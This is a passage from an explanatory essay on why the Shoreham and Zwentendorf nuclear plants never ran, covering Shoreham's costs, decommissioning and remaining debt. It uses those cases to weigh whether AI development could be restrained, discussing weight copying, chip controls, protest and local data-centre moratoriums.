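Customers took on $4.2 billion of the construction cost, to be repaid over 40 years, and all of the $965 million. Shareholders bore the other $1.4 billion of the construction cost, although they could deduct part of it from taxes. They also received no dividends for five years, a loss LILCO valued at about $1 billion.

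Between February 1989 and December 1993, LILCO raised its rates six times, by 4% to 5.4% each time, for a total of about 31%. Consumer prices rose by about 20% over the same period. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32% of the average LILCO bill, or $424 for a household and $3,735 for a business. That summer LILCO's customers paid 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest rate in the country and almost twice the national average of 9.3 cents.

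Customers would have had to pay for much of Shoreham's construction even if the plant had run, but they would have received its electricity in return.

The agreement also removed LILCO's main financial reason for starting the plant, which was to recover its investment. The company could now recover most of it without running Shoreham. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) uses the case to examine how organisations get drawn into failing projects and how they get out. The study found support for a temporal model, in which different forces keep a project going at different stages. Expected profits may matter most at first. Later, managers need to justify what they have spent, and eventually the whole organisation may depend on the project.

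A simpler explanation is that LILCO's managers may have expected at each stage to finish the plant soon and receive a licence. Continuing would then have been reasonable given their forecasts, which were wrong. Either way, LILCO gave up only after the state had offered it a way to recover its money. David McCaffrey's *The Politics of Nuclear Power* (1991) and Joan Aron's *Licensed to Kill?* (1997) are book-length histories of the dispute.

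### Why Seabrook ran

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire faced a similar fight over evacuation but went into service. It stands close to the Massachusetts border, so the 10-mile zone covers parts of both states. Dukakis refused to take part in planning for the Massachusetts side, arguing that nobody could guarantee a safe evacuation. Under the realism rule, the utility wrote a plan without him. The NRC granted a full-power licence in March 1990, and Seabrook began commercial operation that summer.

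Seabrook had the support of its own state. John Sununu, New Hampshire's governor until 1989, strongly backed the plant and then became chief of staff to President George H. W. Bush. Dukakis could withhold cooperation on evacuation, but he did not control the rates of the lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, and could not easily force it to sell. Once the NRC had bypassed his veto, he had little left to bargain with. Cuomo, by contrast, governed the state that set LILCO's rates and had created an agency that could take the company over.

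The finances also differed. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in January 1988, partly because of what it had spent on Seabrook, but the company's creditors and the plant's other owners still stood to gain from running the finished plant. If LILCO had gone bankrupt, a new owner might likewise have bought Shoreham cheaply and started it. The 1989 agreement ruled this out by transferring the plant to an agency that could not lawfully run it. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but since Seabrook started up, the evacuation dispute alone probably would not have kept Shoreham shut.

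### When Shoreham closed

Different sources date the end of Shoreham to different years, often because they mean different events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1989 | LILCO and the state sign the agreement that closes the plant |
| June 1989 | LILCO's shareholders approve it |
| February 1992 | The NRC transfers the licence to LIPA |
| June 1992 | The NRC approves the decommissioning plan and work begins |
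| October 1994 | LIPA announces that decommissioning is complete |
| December 1994 | Senior NRC officials reach the same conclusion |
| May 1995 | The NRC ends the licence |

New York Almanack's *NYS Acquires Former Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant Lands* (2026) dates the plant's abandonment to 1989 and its decommissioning to 1994. The 1994 date fits the end of the physical work, but final approval came in 1995. Tullis's date of 1987 for the shutdown is too early, because LILCO had not yet agreed to close the plant.

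According to the Electric Power Research Institute's *Shoreham decommissioning*, Shoreham was the first large commercial nuclear plant in the United States to be decommissioned, and the NRC supervised the work more closely than earlier projects. LIPA finished on time and within its $186 million budget. It had less success finding a new use for the site. It considered converting the plant to natural gas, but LILCO did not expect to need more generating capacity until at least 2005. Officials also proposed a ferry terminal, which the county's budget office rejected because the service would have taken more than eight years to make a profit.

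### The site and the debt in 2026

The empty plant still stands. LIPA owns it and about 57 acres of land, and has said it has no plans for the main building, according to Newsday. In October 2026 the state announced that it had bought nearly 750 acres of surrounding woods, wetlands and beach for $28.25 million. The land will become the Shoreham Pine Barrens State Forest, with hiking trails and beach access, but officials have not said when it will open.

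LIPA took over LILCO's electricity network in 1998. The deal included refinancing about $3.2 billion of old LILCO debt, most of it connected with Shoreham. LIPA has been writing off the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the value of what it acquired. The Long Island Power Authority's *Quarterly Unaudited Financial Report* (2026) puts the balance at $42.7 million on 30 June 2026, and LIPA planned to write off the rest by October. This balance is an accounting entry for the whole purchase and does not measure what customers still owe for Shoreham, although Newsday describes it as the last of the takeover debt.

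Electricity customers in Suffolk County are still paying a charge that results directly from Shoreham. Local authorities had overvalued the plant for tax purposes, and in 2000 LIPA settled the dispute by giving customers $458 million in rebates and credits, financed with bonds. Since June 2003, Suffolk customers have been repaying those bonds through a surcharge on their bills, which LIPA expected to last about 25 years. At the end of 2025, LIPA still had $197 million to collect, according to the Long Island Power Authority's *Basic Financial Statements and Required Supplementary Information* (2026).

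## What the two plants have in common, and where AI differs

### Two refusals compared

| | Zwentendorf | Shoreham |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the veto | The national electorate; after 1978, either big party could block a restart | The county and state, through evacuation planning; later the state alone, through electricity rates and its power to buy the plant |
| Who bore the loss | The electricity companies that owned it, and through them largely the public | Mostly LILCO's customers; shareholders bore $1.4 billion |
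| What replaced the electricity | A coal and gas plant, hydropower and imports | LILCO's existing supply; it expected to need no new capacity until at least 2005 |
| Whether restart stayed possible | Yes, until the mid-1980s | Technically until dismantling began in 1992, but the new owner could not lawfully run it |
| What made the decision final | Chernobyl, then a constitutional act in 1999 | Sale to a public agency, then dismantling |

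In both cases, somebody other than the owner could refuse to let the plant operate, and the refusal left nobody without electricity. A large number of people also shared most of the financial loss in each case.

The plants differ most in how long the decision not to run them could have been reversed. For years, a change of mind could still have brought Zwentendorf into service, but at Shoreham it would have achieved little after the sale.

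### Could America walk away too?

Before New York and LILCO had reached an agreement, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1987) wrote a column about Zwentendorf for American readers. She wrongly described the reactor as loaded with fuel, but she was right that the power shortages its supporters had predicted never came. She wrote that she "used to think" only Austria could abandon a finished plant, and she gave four reasons. Private investors would bear the loss in the United States, while in Austria it fell on the public budget. Austrian villages had a legal right to refuse a nuclear waste site, which those at the chosen site had used, but Americans had no such right. The United States had a nuclear industry and a nuclear weapons programme with powerful lobbies. And Americans did not hold referendums on nuclear plants, although polls suggested that 78% would have voted no.

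Shoreham closed anyway, under an agreement signed less than two years after her column. New York shifted most of the investors' loss to customers. The law on waste sites did not matter, because local governments could object over evacuation instead. The federal government supported the industry, but a federal licence did not oblige the owner to run the plant. Elected officials made the decision without a referendum.

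Meadows ended by asking whether any country but Austria had a political system flexible and democratic enough to respond to public opinion. Shoreham suggests the American system sometimes was. But Seabrook, which she named alongside it, went into service in 1990 under the same federal rules, so hostile public opinion was not enough by itself to stop a plant.

### A large investment does not force use

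Zwentendorf and Shoreham are counterexamples to the claim that a technology can't be stopped once companies have put a lot of money into it, which is one reason to think AI is unstoppable. The owners had spent billions of schillings on Zwentendorf and billions of dollars on Shoreham. The designs worked and the owners wanted to run the plants, but other people stopped them.

Zwentendorf and Shoreham show that people can leave a finished technology unused, but this rarely happens. With Bataan, Kalkar and the first unit at Lungmen, they make five finished or nearly finished reactors that never went into service. That is about one for every 80 of the 412 reactors running in 2026, and the share would be smaller if it included reactors that ran and have since closed. The plants are also better evidence that people can abandon a project after spending heavily on it than that they will give up large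 future profits. A plant of Zwentendorf's size might have saved its owners tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI companies and their investors expect to gain far more.

Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, written for AI Impacts, extends the argument to a whole industry. Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators added requirements until new plants no longer made financial sense. In 1973, officials projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but it levelled off at about 20%, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks AI could follow the same course.

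He admits that his dates are not quite fair. They run from the start of construction at one plant to the end of construction at another, and work on a reactor in Tennessee began in 1973 and finished in 2016. Utilities also completed many plants under way in 1978, including Seabrook. Regulation therefore stopped new projects much more effectively than existing ones, so his example is less useful for AI systems that companies have already built.

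Heninger quotes several people who expect a long halt to AI to end badly. The blogger Scott Alexander saw a more than 50% chance that, without AI, people would end up dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years. Heninger agrees that the dangers Alexander names, such as engineered pandemics and economic stagnation, are real, but thinks none of them is nearly that likely. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett argue that an indefinite pause would require something like a worldwide police state, because research could otherwise move to countries with looser rules, and better algorithms might eventually make human-level AI possible on a personal computer. Heninger replies that innovation depends on a few cities with unusual concentrations of talent and capital, and that when regulation crushes one, the work typically does not move abroad.

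The disagreement is partly about time. Barnett accepts that ordinary institutions might hold back AI research for 50 years, but not for 1,000. Heninger's historical cases mostly cover about 50 years too, and he doubts that a police state would be any more likely to last 1,000 years. In his view, a lasting restriction needs an institution that survives for one generation and then persuades the next. Austria has managed this so far, 48 years after its referendum.

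Heninger's examples are nearly all successes, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. He acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban and that the effective bans took a concerted effort.

### How much did protest matter?

Protesters helped to stop both plants. Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to estimate how much protest has contributed to restraint in other cases. He was answering the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who argues that general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, nearly always spread. Harrison thinks that electricity and the printing press are poor comparisons, because lone inventors developed such technologies, while a few very rich companies are building AI amid competition between states. He looked instead for technologies with similar forces behind them and similar reasons for opposing them. For each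 case, he estimated this difference:

effect of protest = probability of restraint with protest − probability of restraint without it

He puts the effect at 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's exit from nuclear power between 2011 and 2023. The companies stood to lose around €73 billion in extra profits from a 2010 law extending the lives of their plants. He estimates 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision to give up nuclear weapons. He gives no figure for Austria or Shoreham.

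These numbers are informed guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He also wrongly writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power; it ran four plants before closing them. He chose cases in which people protested and restraint followed, so his study can't show how often protest fails.

In the comments, Jobst Heitzig noticed that the original formula subtracted the probability without protest from 100%, rather than from the probability with protest. If protest raised the chance of a phase-out from 40% to 60%, its effect was 20 points, but that formula would give 60. Harrison corrected the definition. Mikhail Samin objected to the comparison with AI, arguing that none of the industries in the study could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments did not regard any of them as uniquely important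 for competitiveness. Harrison answered that technology companies actually spent hundreds of millions a year on lobbying, similar to other industries activists had beaten. He conceded that AI may matter more strategically. This is the more serious objection, because a government that fears falling behind has its own reason to resist protesters.

Another reader, Michael Dello, pointed out that people were already using nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and modified crops when societies began to refuse them. With human-level AI, a refusal after first use might come too late. Zwentendorf would have been a better precedent for Harrison on this point, since Austria refused the plant before its reactor ran.

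### Models can be copied, and used without release

Unlike a reactor, a trained AI model is something people can copy and carry away, because it consists of its weights, a file of numbers. If somebody steals the weights, the company can delete its own copy, but the thief will still have one. Toby Ord finds that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and concludes that similar security today would not stop key ideas about AI from leaking. Sophia Hatz (2025) reports this in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

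Supporters of regulation reply that weights are useless without computers. The largest models need many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could control the chips much as they control uranium. But as Hatz notes, even advocates of this approach concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Chip controls could therefore prevent the training of a new model more reliably than the use of a stolen one.

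A company can also keep using a model it withholds from the public, whereas Zwentendorf stood idle and harmed nobody. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own systems' move to newer encryption standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

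The companies withheld the methods, but the models had already run and produced results that mattered outside the laboratory. This is closer to Shoreham's low-power testing than to Zwentendorf. An AI equivalent of Zwentendorf would require stopping a company from running a model internally, or from training it at all.

Shoreham also suggests how a government might do this. The NRC issued separate permissions for low-power testing and for full power, and an AI regulator could likewise require separate permissions for training, internal use and release. AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whichever model its computers are training or running. One argument for allowing tests, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, is that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

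### Electricity had substitutes

Electricity is the same whatever produces it, so by not using Zwentendorf, Austrians lost nothing they could notice except money. AI has uses in research, business and war, so a country that gave up advanced AI would have no single replacement for it, and its rivals would probably keep improving theirs. Companies can also earn money from a new model soon after training it, while a nuclear plant earns nothing during the years it takes to build.

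Harrison sees the lack of substitutes as a reason for pessimism. The chemical company DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because it expected to profit from selling alternatives. AI companies have no comparable product to sell instead of their best models.

Heninger answers that politicians cannot know that AI will bring the promised growth. They have only heard promises, as they have for other technologies. This was more persuasive when he wrote it in 2023 than it is now that unreleased models are finding flaws in widely used cryptography. A better answer is that restraint need not cover all AI. Samin, for example, wants governments to block systems that could kill everyone while allowing many narrower ones. Those narrower systems, together with human workers, could do much of what the blocked ones would have done. But if the most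 dangerous systems are also by far the most useful, refusing them still means giving up a lot.

### Refusing alone

Austria's refusal removed the risk of an accident on the Danube near Vienna, but not the risk from reactors in other countries, and fallout from Chernobyl reached Austria eight years later. Still, a reactor mostly endangers people who live fairly near it. The worst harms feared from advanced AI would cross borders, so a country that refused to build it could lose the benefits and still face the danger. The cryptographic findings are a small example of this. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so if one had held back, the other would still have made its discovery. The companies add in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

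However, very few countries and companies can develop the most advanced AI, and at several stages of the chip supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A refusal by the United States would therefore have a much larger effect than Austria's did. Heninger adds that American authorities often enforce their law against people and companies abroad. Other major powers might still refuse to join in. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one study in Hatz's review. The same study suggests that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and found that limiting the spread was in their interest.

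Some communities are already refusing AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several towns there banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. In the year up to 4 November, 46 of 47 local measures went in favour of tighter controls (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for statewide pauses (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). New York, which once bought Shoreham to close it, decided in July to block new large data centres for up to a year (ABC News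 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*).

AI thus depends on physical sites that local people can refuse, much as Suffolk County refused to plan for an accident. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay about 2.3 gigawatts (GW), or 11%, of the 21 GW planned in the areas they cover, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. By comparison, 38 GW is due to come online in 2027. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two figures are compatible, because opponents can hold up a project without a moratorium and many delayed projects may still go ahead.

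Most of these votes concerned unbuilt data centres, so they resemble the early protests against planned reactors more than the refusal of a finished one. Voters worried mainly about water, electricity and noise. A company could satisfy them by building somewhere else, and an AI model works just as well from a distant data centre. Local vetoes would restrain AI itself only if so many places used them that companies ran short of sites.

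### The knowledge remains

Once LIPA had dismantled Shoreham, nobody could start it again. A government can close a data centre and delete a model, but researchers will still know how to train another one.

Engineers still knew how to build reactors after Shoreham closed, and Austria has kept its ban for decades while its neighbours ran nuclear plants. Knowledge is not enough without money, equipment and permission. AI also requires these, but the equipment needed may shrink as algorithms improve, so a limit on chips that works today may fail later. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would go to other industries. He may be right about open commercial research, but a state that kept working in secret would have less reason to slow down.

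For this reason, restraint on AI would probably look more like Zwentendorf in the early 1980s than like Shoreham after 1992. Restarting would remain possible, and people would have to keep deciding against it.

### What made restraint easier in the past

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas names three features that helped states and companies give up technologies on their own, and he considers them weak or absent for AI. The first is a long development path with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable along the way. Shoreham fits this, but AI companies can sell one model while they develop the next. The second is control by a single institution. Each plant had one owner, which could be bought out or forbidden to operate it, whereas several competing companies are developing AI. The third is public aversion. Maas's 2022 assessment of it looks dated after the votes on data centres, though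 people who object to a noisy data centre nearby may not mind the models it runs.

Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. He still regards restraint as a backup worth preparing, and suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties to measures such as redirecting investment in computer hardware.

Hatz draws a more hopeful conclusion from such differences, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because we can learn from why it would fail. Nuclear history also provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, and it shows that governments once seriously discussed proposals as radical as handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Her selection of studies favours this conclusion, since she included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Most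 concern weapons and treaties, and few deal with power plants.

Some of the works she reviews do discuss the safety rules for nuclear plants. One recommends requiring AI developers to show, before going ahead, that certain risks are below a set limit. Shoreham shows how much the burden of proof matters, because its opponents could block the licence only as long as LILCO had to prove that an evacuation would work without their help.
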